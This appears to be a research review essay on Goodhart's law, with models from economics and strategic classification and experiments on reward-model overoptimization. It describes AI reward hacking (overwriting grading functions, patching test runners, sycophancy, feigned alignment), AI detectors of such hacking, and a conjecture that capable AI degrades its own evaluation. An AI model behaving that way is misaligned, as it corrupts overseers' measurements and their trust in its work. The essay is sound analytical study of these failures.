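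*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautiously applies the four types to several failures of language models, such as a preference for long answers and pretending to share the trainers' aims. It calls these failures "candidate analogues" of the types and warns that the classification cannot establish which mechanism a failure has.

Researchers who build datasets of reward hacking, in which an AI model scores well without doing the intended task, tend to sort cases by behavior. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines 92,761 entries from 11 public datasets under six headings: gaming the style of an output, sycophancy, gaming an evaluation, exploiting the environment, tampering with the reward, and deception. It merges 54 subcategories from one source alone.

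Like the older lists, the six headings have unclear boundaries. Modifying a test counts as gaming an evaluation, patching the program that runs the tests as exploiting the environment, and overwriting the function that grades the answer as tampering with the reward. All three are metric manipulation. The finer labels may still be useful for monitoring. The four stronger AI detectors that Quan and colleagues compared by category correctly classified 98–100% of the reward-tampering cases but only 54–72% of the environment cases. This gap may be partly chance, since there were at most 43 environment cases.

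Studies have measured agreement between raters on simpler questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) compares two AI judges on whether a run involved reward hacking, over 1,258 runs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) comes closer to motive. Its judges read the reasoning that a model wrote before a confirmed hack and labeled whether the model acknowledged, hid or disguised the hack. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human on 87.3% of 150 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). That agreement is respectable, but the raters had a written record of the model's reasoning, and nobody has such a record for an ambulance control room.

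No comparable study seems to exist for the four types or for Smith's eight consequences. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggested starting with existing collections of AI failures and perverse incentives and sorting every example into the four types. To measure agreement, at least two people would have to do this separately. They should probably also record which facts they assumed, because in cases like the ambulance target, two raters who agree about the scheme could still disagree about whether anyone meant to cheat.

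## Formal models that contain both the agent and the causal structure

A regulator would need only one of the two classifications if it could infer what agents had done from how the link between the metric and the goal had broken, or the reverse. Checking whether this is possible requires a model that includes both an agent with something to gain and an account of how its actions affect the metric and the goal. Economists and computer scientists have built several such models, and others that leave out one part to see what still follows.

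### Effort goes where the pay is

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) provides the standard economic model. They wrote it while Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills on the test.

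In the model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks. The regulator can measure performance on some of them, usually with error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. Suppose the regulator can measure the teaching of basic skills but not the teaching of creative thinking, and teachers do some of the second without extra pay. If measurement is exact, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

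bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and d is how much unmeasured effort a teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and d = 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If d is 1.5, the best bonus is −2, so the regulator should penalize high scores. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative, and at d = −0.5 the best bonus rises to 14. Measurement error moves the best bonus closer to zero, because teachers who dislike risk want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.

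Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the homeowner divides them. In this case the best contract contains no bonus, even for finishing on time.

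Suppose the contractor is content to work 40 hours, and the job's value is the square root of the product of hours spent on care and hours spent on speed. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for 20 hours of each, which gives a value of 20. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends every hour on speed and the value falls to zero. The drop is abrupt because the contractor is otherwise indifferent between the tasks. A contractor who took some pride in careful work would shift fewer hours to speed.

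This is tunnel vision, derived from three assumptions: effort is limited, the metric omits a task, and the agent prefers more pay. The model suggests remedies that involve the agent's job as well as the metric. A regulator can put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay large bonuses only in the first. Alternatively, the regulator can give the agent a stake in what the regulator cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profits. The franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason to protect it.

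In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manipulation could replace measurement error in their model. If an agent can inflate its score at some cost, one can choose that cost so that the best bonus is the same as with an honest agent and a noisy measure. A regulator could therefore set the right bonus without knowing whether it faced noise or manipulation, but it would need to know which it faced to choose between a better test and an auditor.

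### The same neglect without a motive

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives a similar kind of neglect from a model without pay, effort or preferences. The state of the world is a list of features, and the regulator wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum value. The metric rises with some features and leaves out at least one.

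An optimizer then changes the state until the metric is as high as resources allow. Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature has its lowest possible value in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the metric, and spending those resources on a measured feature would raise the metric, so the process would not have reached the maximum. The theorem holds however the process searches, and whether or not it has any aims.

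Their example is a program that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the program starts with values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the metric counts only revenue and engagement, the program ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1.

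The metric is accurate throughout, since revenue and engagement do rise. The damage comes from the shared budget, which the equations for Manheim and Garrabrant's four types don't include. The closest they come is Garrabrant's example in which only points inside a circle can occur. The budget's absence from the equations helps explain why tunnel vision was so hard to match with a mechanism.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a shared budget can also explain why correlations disappear when the metric is optimized. Suppose the regulator cares only about one feature but uses another as its metric because the two have tended to rise together. If the two features compete for the same resources, maximizing the metric drives the feature the regulator cares about to its minimum.

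Although the two models predict similar neglect, the lack of a motive changes which remedies work. A smaller bonus can reduce an employee's neglect, and removing the bonus may eliminate it. But halving every value of a metric doesn't change where its maximum is, so a process that only maximizes the metric reaches the same result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. In the first, the optimizer keeps every omitted feature at its starting value, so any gain on a suitably chosen metric is a gain for the goal. This is difficult when nobody has a list of the omitted features. In the second, the regulator keeps replacing the metric so that it covers whatever currently matters most. A well-chosen metric then guarantees improvement for a while, provided the optimizer wastes nothing. An optimizer that may waste resources could destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny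 gain in a measured one, so there would be no guarantee and the only safe choice would be to switch the optimizer off at once.

Neth objects that choosing each new metric requires knowing how much every feature matters at that moment, and the regulator used a metric because it couldn't measure this. He suggests instead stopping optimization when things start getting worse. This requires knowing only whether things are improving or getting worse, but that can also be hard to tell when the harm is delayed.

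### When the neglect does harm

Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always bad. In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y can sum to at most 5, the goal is x + 2y, and the metric is y. Maximizing the metric puts all the resources into y, which also gives the goal its highest possible value, 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise say that the outcome in their first theorem may not be suboptimal.

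In another of Neth's examples the metric does cost something. The goal is x + y, the metric is x, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Among feasible points, the goal is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The metric is highest when y is zero and x is about 4.25, where the goal is only about 4.25. Cutting y from 1 to 0 raises x by less than 0.08, which is a poor trade for the goal.

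Whether the regulator is worse off than before depends on the starting point. The table assumes that the optimizer uses up any spare resources to raise x before it starts cutting y.

| Starting point (x, y) | Goal at the start | Highest value on the way | Goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

A regulator that starts at (2, 2) gains from the metric even if it never stops optimizing, though it would gain much more by stopping early.

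Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which harm is certain. For every level of the goal, the set of states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the features' lower bounds, must be compact, meaning that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every metric that omits a feature, the goal eventually falls below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

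Neth finds this condition too weak in one way, because of the proviso, and too strong in another. His example satisfies compactness, but when the process starts at (2, 2), the lower bound on y stops it before it does net harm. If y could fall to −1, the end point would be worth about 3.3, less than the starting value of 4.

The condition is too strong because it rules out any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states. A regulator that starts at (3, 3) still ends up with a state it likes less, but compactness no longer holds.

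He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the metric then can't give the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the metric then ends in a worse state than the starting one.

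In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Given the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is still useful because a regulator can sometimes judge whether it holds without measuring anything. For example, the managers of an eye department could have worked out that no number of new appointments would make up for having no follow-up appointments.

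All these results describe where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a regulator that drops a metric after a year may never reach the harmful stage. Neth also notes that the model leaves out strategic interaction. The optimizer doesn't react to the regulator's plans and can't falsify the metric.

### Gaming or improvement

Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for the study of agents that react to a rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who can spend money or effort to change their own features before the Jury applies the rule. Its example is a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of this can buy books and leave them unread.

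The Jury's score depends on whether its decision is right for the Contestant's original features. This suits the example of the unread books, but it treats every response as gaming, even when a pupil studies harder to get into the school.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) remove that restriction by treating any response to a rule as an intervention in a causal model. They say a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average true outcome, and gaming if they don't.

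One of their examples is a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they have improved, but if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, they have gamed the rule. Applicants do the same thing in both cases, perhaps with the same motive, so one can't infer the causal structure from their behavior.

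The reverse derivation fails too. Miller and colleagues give a case in which practice raises skill and skill raises a test score, and the rule rewards only the score. The score doesn't affect skill, so one might expect pure gaming. But students can raise the score directly, for example by memorizing old tests, or change how much they practice as well. What they do depends on the costs. Let a be the change in practice and b the change in the score, and suppose the cost is

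½ × (a² + 2cab + (1 + c²)b²)

A student who maximizes the score minus this cost chooses a = −c and b = 1, where c describes how the two activities interact.

| Interaction between practice and memorizing | Change in practice | Change in score | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other cheaper (c = −0.5) | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| None (c = 0) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Each makes the other more expensive (c = 0.5) | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

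Every row has the same causal diagram, metric and rise in score. Only the students' costs differ, and that difference turns gaming into improvement. The reason is the same as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a bonus for one task can encourage another if doing the first makes the second easier.

Neither classification can therefore be derived from the other. Predicting whether a metric will fail requires both a causal diagram, to show which actions would help the goal, and a model of the agent, to show which actions the agent will take.

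Whether a change counts as improvement depends on which outcome the regulator chooses, not on motive. A teacher who raises basic skills at the expense of creative thinking has improved if the outcome is basic skills, but may have gamed the rule if the outcome is education as a whole.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a regulator can't avoid causal questions. Any procedure that always found a rule encouraging improvement, or correctly reported that none existed, could be used to discover causes. For two linked variables, one would treat the second as the outcome and let agents change only the first. If the procedure found a rule, the first variable would affect the second; otherwise, the second would affect the first. Repeating this for each link would give the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. The proof assumes that one already knows which variables are linked, and that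 changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect.

This means that a regulator whose incentives reliably work has got the causes right, knowingly or not. Good incentives are still possible, since experiments can often reveal causes.

Improvement can also make a metric less accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, point out that any change in people's true outcomes, for better or worse, may worsen a rule's predictions. They divide features into those that affect the outcome and those that only correlate with it. When people change a feature that only correlates with the outcome, the same value no longer predicts the same outcome. When they change a feature that affects the outcome, the old relation still holds if the feature is unrelated to any unobserved causes. Even then, the rule may be inaccurate for values that were rare before the change.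 A regulator therefore can't conclude from worsening predictions that people are gaming the rule.

### Several agents, and next year's target

In his paper on failures among several agents, Manheim lists five kinds:

- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't anticipate.
- **Coordination failure:** agents get in each other's way even though their goals could be compatible.
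- **Adversarial optimization:** one agent exploits the gaps in another's model.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** one agent feeds another false data, or hides true data from it.
- **Goal co-option:** one agent takes control of the system another runs on and alters its rewards, data or output.

The paper is more cautious than Manheim's later claim that every such failure is also a single-agent failure. It says that one can understand all five by looking at how the agents' models of the world fail. Accidental steering is the only one it explicitly describes as looking much like a single-agent failure.

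Accidental steering reduces well to a statistical or causal mechanism. Suppose a fish stock survives a total catch of up to 10 but collapses above that, and three fleets each take 4. Each fleet is well below the limit, but together they take 12 and the stock collapses. This is an extremal failure by change of regime, and it is new only in being caused by three parties.

Coordination failure is harder to reduce to modeling error, because everyone can lose even when nobody's model is wrong. In one of Manheim's examples, researchers compete for a fixed pool of grants and spend time on applications that they could have spent on research. Each may know exactly how much research time this takes up and still have a reason to write more applications, because their share of the grants depends on what the others write.

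Ratchet effects are a harder test, and Manheim's paper has no model of a target that moves with past performance. A simple model needs only two years. A factory makes 100 tractors a year with ordinary effort and can make up to 120 with extra effort, which lowers the manager's payoff by 0.4 points per extra tractor. The ministry gives the manager one point for each tractor above the target and deducts one for each below it. The target is 100 in the first year and 100 plus a share, k, of the first year's surplus in the second.

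An extra tractor in the first year gains the manager one point now and loses k points later, so it is worth 1 − k. If k is 0.5, that outweighs the effort, and the manager makes 120 tractors in both years. If k is 0.7, an extra tractor is worth only 0.3 points, which doesn't outweigh the effort, so the manager makes 100 in the first year and 120 in the second, and the ministry gets 220 tractors instead of 240.

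The link between metric and goal is intact, as in the earlier tractor example. But if we treat output as the ministry's measure of the factory's capacity, the manager's restraint would be a causal failure.

That reading works only if the ministry was trying to learn something. Suppose engineers have already told the ministry that the factory can make 120 tractors, but the law requires the ministry to base each target on last year's output. The manager still holds back, for the same reason and by the same amount. The ministry has no false belief to correct, and the loss comes entirely from the payment rule.

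Manheim's reduction may still hold for the failures he meant it to cover, because his paper excludes failures that don't directly involve pushing a metric too far, and a manager who holds back is pushing the metric too little. But a classification that excludes such cases doesn't cover everything on the lists of what measured people do.

The other models don't produce ratchets either, because a ratchet requires both a regulator that updates its target and an agent that looks ahead. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent chooses its effort once, under a fixed contract. They consider the model best suited to short periods such as a month or a quarter. Horowitz and Rosenfeld let the regulator retrain its rule over several rounds, but people respond to each rule without considering how their response will affect the next one.

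### Working within an evaluation and degrading it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. The regulator is a developer who cares about many dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The AI has a limited amount of computation to divide among them all. Its behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on how far training has given it the developer's own priorities:

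- weight on an evaluated dimension = λr + (1 − λ)w
- weight on any other dimension = (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the developer values the dimension, r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation. Wang and Huang assume only that the AI behaves as if it maximized quality with these weights, not that it wants anything.

Their paper mixes proofs with conjectures:

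| Result | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | The AI puts too little effort into unevaluated dimensions, and the developer loses by it | Proved |
| Corollary 1 | An index shows which dimensions will get too much or too little effort | The paper gives a proof, but part of the result is false |
| Proposition 2, first two parts | As the AI gets more tools, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers falls toward zero | Proved from an assumption about how tools interact |
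| Proposition 2, third part | The resulting distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of coverage | Relies on a step that Proposition 1 doesn't establish |
| Corollary 2 | Wider evaluation and better-absorbed priorities make each other more valuable | Intuition only |
| Conjecture 1 | Above some level of capability, the AI spends resources on degrading the evaluation | Partial analysis |
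| Conjecture 2 | Just above that level, a more capable AI may leave the developer worse off | Conjecture that depends on the first |

Under its assumptions, the first proposition guarantees some distortion, but the distortion can be small. Suppose a developer values correct code and readable code equally, with w = 1 for each. The tests reward only correctness, with r = 0.9, and λ is 0.5. The weights are then 0.95 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. If quality is the square root of effort, the AI puts about 78 of its 100 units of effort into correctness and 22 into readability, where the developer would want 50 in each. The total value is only about 4.5% lower than with an even split.

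The example also contradicts the first corollary. Under that corollary, an evaluated dimension gets too little effort if its index, the AI's weight on it divided by the developer's, is below 1. Correctness has an index of 0.95 but gets far too much effort. The true threshold depends on all the weights together and isn't 1. Dimensions above the threshold get too much effort and those below it get too little, so a developer could still use the index to see which dimensions are most at risk.

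The second proposition depends on how the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then cover 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 10% for 100. The result assumes that a constant share of all pairs interact. If each of 100 tools interacted with only three others, there would be 250 dimensions, and an evaluation of the same size could cover them all. The count also treats all dimensions alike, although many of the uncovered ones may hardly matter.

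In Wang and Huang's model, the developer's goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. An overall score with the right weights would therefore cause no distortion, and the difficulty is getting the weights right. Wang and Huang reject an overall score as a solution because they say a single number covers only one dimension, but a weighted sum covers all of them.

All these results describe what Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime, in which the evaluation is fixed and the AI moves effort toward whatever the evaluation covers. In their Campbell regime, the AI uses some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant use the labels differently, applying Campbell's law to an agent that exploits a fixed metric. Behaviorally, the Goodhart regime resembles tunnel vision, while the Campbell regime is closer to misrepresentation, though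 the AI need not report anything false.

The first conjecture is that a weak AI puts all its resources into its work, while a sufficiently capable one gains more by degrading the evaluation. Wang and Huang argue that extra effort on the work brings diminishing returns, so at some point manipulation should become more rewarding. They compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their account, the AI's aims stay the same and only its resources grow.

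They acknowledge that a full proof would have to show how the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability. A more basic gap is that, under the objective they use for the propositions, an AI that makes a dimension impossible to evaluate loses the reward for that dimension, so it has no reason to do this. The conjecture assumes the AI gets credit for work the evaluator can no longer judge. That is plausible, since a human reviewer may approve a long and confusing answer, but the model doesn't include it.

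Wang and Huang also describe a passive version, in which evaluation gets worse because more capable systems produce longer and more complicated work. A developer who saw only that the evaluator was missing more couldn't tell this from deliberate degradation. A better evaluator should help in the passive case, but an AI that gains from being hard to evaluate would have a reason to adapt to the new evaluator too.

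## Experiments and observations on optimizers that do not plan

The lists of behavior come mostly from studies of people who knew they were being measured. If the same behaviors appear in systems that cannot know this, they don't require strategy, though strategy may still matter in hospitals and factories. Machine learning is a good place to look because researchers can optimize a metric as hard as they like and observe what happens to the goal.

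### A program in place of human judges

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a metric for human approval. By 2022 developers had often seen answers get worse when they optimized this score too much, but human judgments cost too much for anyone to measure the effect carefully.

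In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost by replacing the people with another program, a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They treated this "gold" model's score as the goal. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters), whose scores were the metrics.

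The researchers raised the metric in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same question, and a program keeps the one with the highest metric score. The model does not change. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model the policy in both cases.

The table shows best-of-n selection on one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

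| Answers written | Answer with the best metric score | Metric score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. To compare different amounts of optimization, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the final mix of answers has moved from the original mix. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score is zero, the average gold scores fit these formulas:

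best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how strongly the curve bends down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. It would return to zero when d is 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

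Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization did less damage. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its original answers had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

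### Matching the curves to the four types

Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's types to interpret these curves. As in the earlier worked case, regressional failure removes a constant share of every gain, so it slows the rise in the gold score but can't make the score fall. They therefore looked for regressional failure in the gap between the metric's slope and α.

They attributed the downturn, and therefore most of β, to extremal failure. As optimization continues, the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

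In the example above, suppose the metric score rises by 1.4 for each unit of d. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, where the metric score is 3.5. Regressional failure accounts for 1 of the 2.25 shortfall, and extremal failure accounts for the other 1.25. When d is 5, regressional failure accounts for 2 and extremal failure for 5.

This division is an interpretation that the experiment didn't test. It relies on the metric rising in a roughly straight line, and the researchers couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the metric score. It also assumes that the errors aren't heavy-tailed, since heavy-tailed errors can bend the curve down too. One part of the argument can be made firmer by using the earlier result that, with independent errors, selection can't do worse on average than a random choice. The fitted formula eventually falls below that level, so if it holds that far, the reward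 model's errors must be larger for bad answers.

The researchers didn't expect adversarial failure, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the metric on purpose. They warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable systems. For reinforcement learning, their assumption that the models were too weak was reasonable but untested. The argument is stronger for best-of-n selection, because the policy writes the same kinds of answers whether the program will choose from ten or 60,000, so its answers can't be a response to the amount of pressure. The gold score falls because of how the program picks, much as the specialist hospital trusts won awards without changing anything.

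### What experiments since 2022 have changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the same rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

But an imperfect metric doesn't always produce this curve. A metric that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how accurate the metric is among the best answers, not on its average accuracy.

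The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how much extra training data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, a regulator chooses among answers with independent, normally distributed goal values. It has M comparisons to learn from and may not exceed a KL divergence of K. The largest possible gain is then roughly proportional to

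√min(log M, K)

When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula implies that a developer should let K grow only as fast as log M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, trained on labels without noise, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and plain log M accounted for 99.0%. The evidence that the peak grows very slowly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root, although the square root predicted significantly better for the larger reward models.

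Other results suggest that a more accurate metric is not always a better one to optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose the better of two stories. Their gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

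On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In three of the eight, the difference could be due to chance. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

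Even for a single judge, higher accuracy sometimes led to a worse policy. Training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. In another run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 (on a scale like chess ratings) and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training.

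Policy size also seemed to matter more than in the 2022 study. With reasoning judges, the largest policy's gold rating peaked at around step 130, while the ratings of the two smallest policies were still near their best at around step 460. The two studies aren't quite comparable on this point, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and the earlier researchers measured KL divergence.

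Many developers now score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge program checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a cheap judge and regularly had a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, grade the same answers. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak.

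*MetaRubric* (2026) describes cases in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the answer leaves out the required information. The policy hasn't stated anything false, and the error is entirely the judge's, but training can still favor the answers that benefit from it.

Yang and colleagues randomly removed some of the criteria at each training step. On the science questions, removing about half of them raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peak score barely changed, and the score still declined afterwards, though by less. The gains were smaller on the medical questions, and the smallest policy showed none there.

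Randomly removing criteria during training resembles Bevan and Hood's proposal to make hospital measurement less predictable. A hospital manager could respond to the announcement of such a change alone, but a policy in training makes no predictions and can respond only to the changed rewards. Random removal seems to help the policy because a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward at every step.

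### When researchers know the goal

These experiments avoid two problems in studying hospitals. The researchers have a score for the goal, so they can see when it stops improving while the metric still rises, which a regulator with only a hospital's report can't do. The researchers can also vary the pressure and hold everything else constant. A best-of-n experiment can generate 60,000 answers to each question and keep the one that scores highest on the metric, but nobody could rerun a year of the English health service 60,000 times and keep the run with the best waiting times.

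However, the goal in these experiments is also a program's score. The gold model in the riddle example scored "a pothole" slightly higher than "a sponge", and most people would probably disagree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. A gold model can also share faults with the judges it is supposed to check. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it picked those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highly rated verdict-only run opened with the same line.

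Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge couldn't make its score fall while the cheap judge's score rises, but a bias that changes as the answers change could. So they looked at the answers themselves.

The set-up also excludes much of what happens in organizations. The policy has no salary and no superior to deceive, it can't edit its recorded score, and a high score doesn't lead to a harder test later. So the experiments can show that a behavior occurs without strategy, but not that it usually does in organizations, where people may reach the same result on purpose.

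### Bounties, drugs and newborn marsupials

John and colleagues argue that metric failures in very different fields have a common cause. They say that pressure toward failure arises whenever some feedback rewards or selects agents according to the metric and there are many ways to raise the metric, some of which don't serve the goal. They write that words such as "hacking" and "gaming" often imply human intentions, but that the process can work without such intentions.

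| Case | Regulator | Agent | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat bounty in Hanoi | French colonial government | Residents | Rat tails delivered | Fewer rats |
| Social media | The company that runs the platform | Videos and other content | Clicks and time spent | Entertainment, for example |
| Addiction | Brain circuits that set priorities among actions | Neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals | The person's well-being |
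| Newborn marsupials | Mother | Newborn | Speed in finding a teat | Healthy offspring |

Only the Hanoi case clearly involves planning. Officials paid a cent per rat tail, and people began breeding rats to sell the tails. The other agents can't plan. Videos, for example, can't respond to a click count, but the ones that attract clicks still spread.

Dopamine normally helps the brain learn which actions are worth repeating. An addictive drug raises dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the connections associated with taking the drug, whether or not it benefits the person. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine in general, which makes other activities seem less valuable, and the person may neglect food or company. In marsupials, strong forearms help a newborn reach a teat before its siblings. They may also have limited what marsupials could evolve into, which might explain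 why there are no marsupial whales or bats.

Metrics can fail among humans even when nobody acts strategically. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath in which nobody changes their methods in response to incentives. Laboratories that cut corners publish more and therefore train more of the next generation. Suppose one laboratory in ten uses quick methods, and each quick laboratory produces three successors for every two from a careful one. After ten generations, about 86% of laboratories use quick methods, though every scientist is honestly doing what their supervisor taught them. An observer would see the usual signs of measure fixation and might look for someone to blame.

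Motives can still matter in such a system. In Braganza's model, scientists who care about the goal hold back the spread of practices that serve only the metric, but competition limits how far they can act on that concern.

### Can selection do what a planner does?

The journal published 20 commentaries with the article. The most relevant one here, by Jonathan Bartlett, objects that John and colleagues confuse two meanings of "selection". A person can choose an action now because of a benefit they expect later, but natural selection acts only on what is useful at present and eliminates a trait that is not yet useful, even if it would become so later. Bartlett argues that treating the two as equivalent credits natural selection with more than it can do.

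The authors reply that they never meant to equate them. They claim only a "functional equivalence", which explains why metrics fail in both kinds of system, and accept that the processes differ in other ways. They also ask where Bartlett would put intermediate cases such as animal decision-making and the immune system.

The reply works for any behavior that raises the score immediately. A drug that raises dopamine and a laboratory that publishes more both gain an advantage right away, so no foresight is needed. But Bartlett's distinction matters when an agent has to accept a lower score now for a later benefit. For those behaviors, functional equivalence has to be shown case by case.

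Another commentator, Moldoveanu, suggested that metrics fail because agents understand the task better than their regulators do. The authors agreed that this is often true but pointed out that agents needn't be sophisticated, since many are passively selected.

Nonacs raised a different problem, that whether a case counts as a failure depends on the goal one assigns. If a peahen's goal is to have attractive sons, a peacock's extravagant tail serves it well. The authors accept this and say that a failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, agent and goal. This leaves some biological examples open to dispute, unlike the reward model experiments, where the researchers fix the goal in advance.

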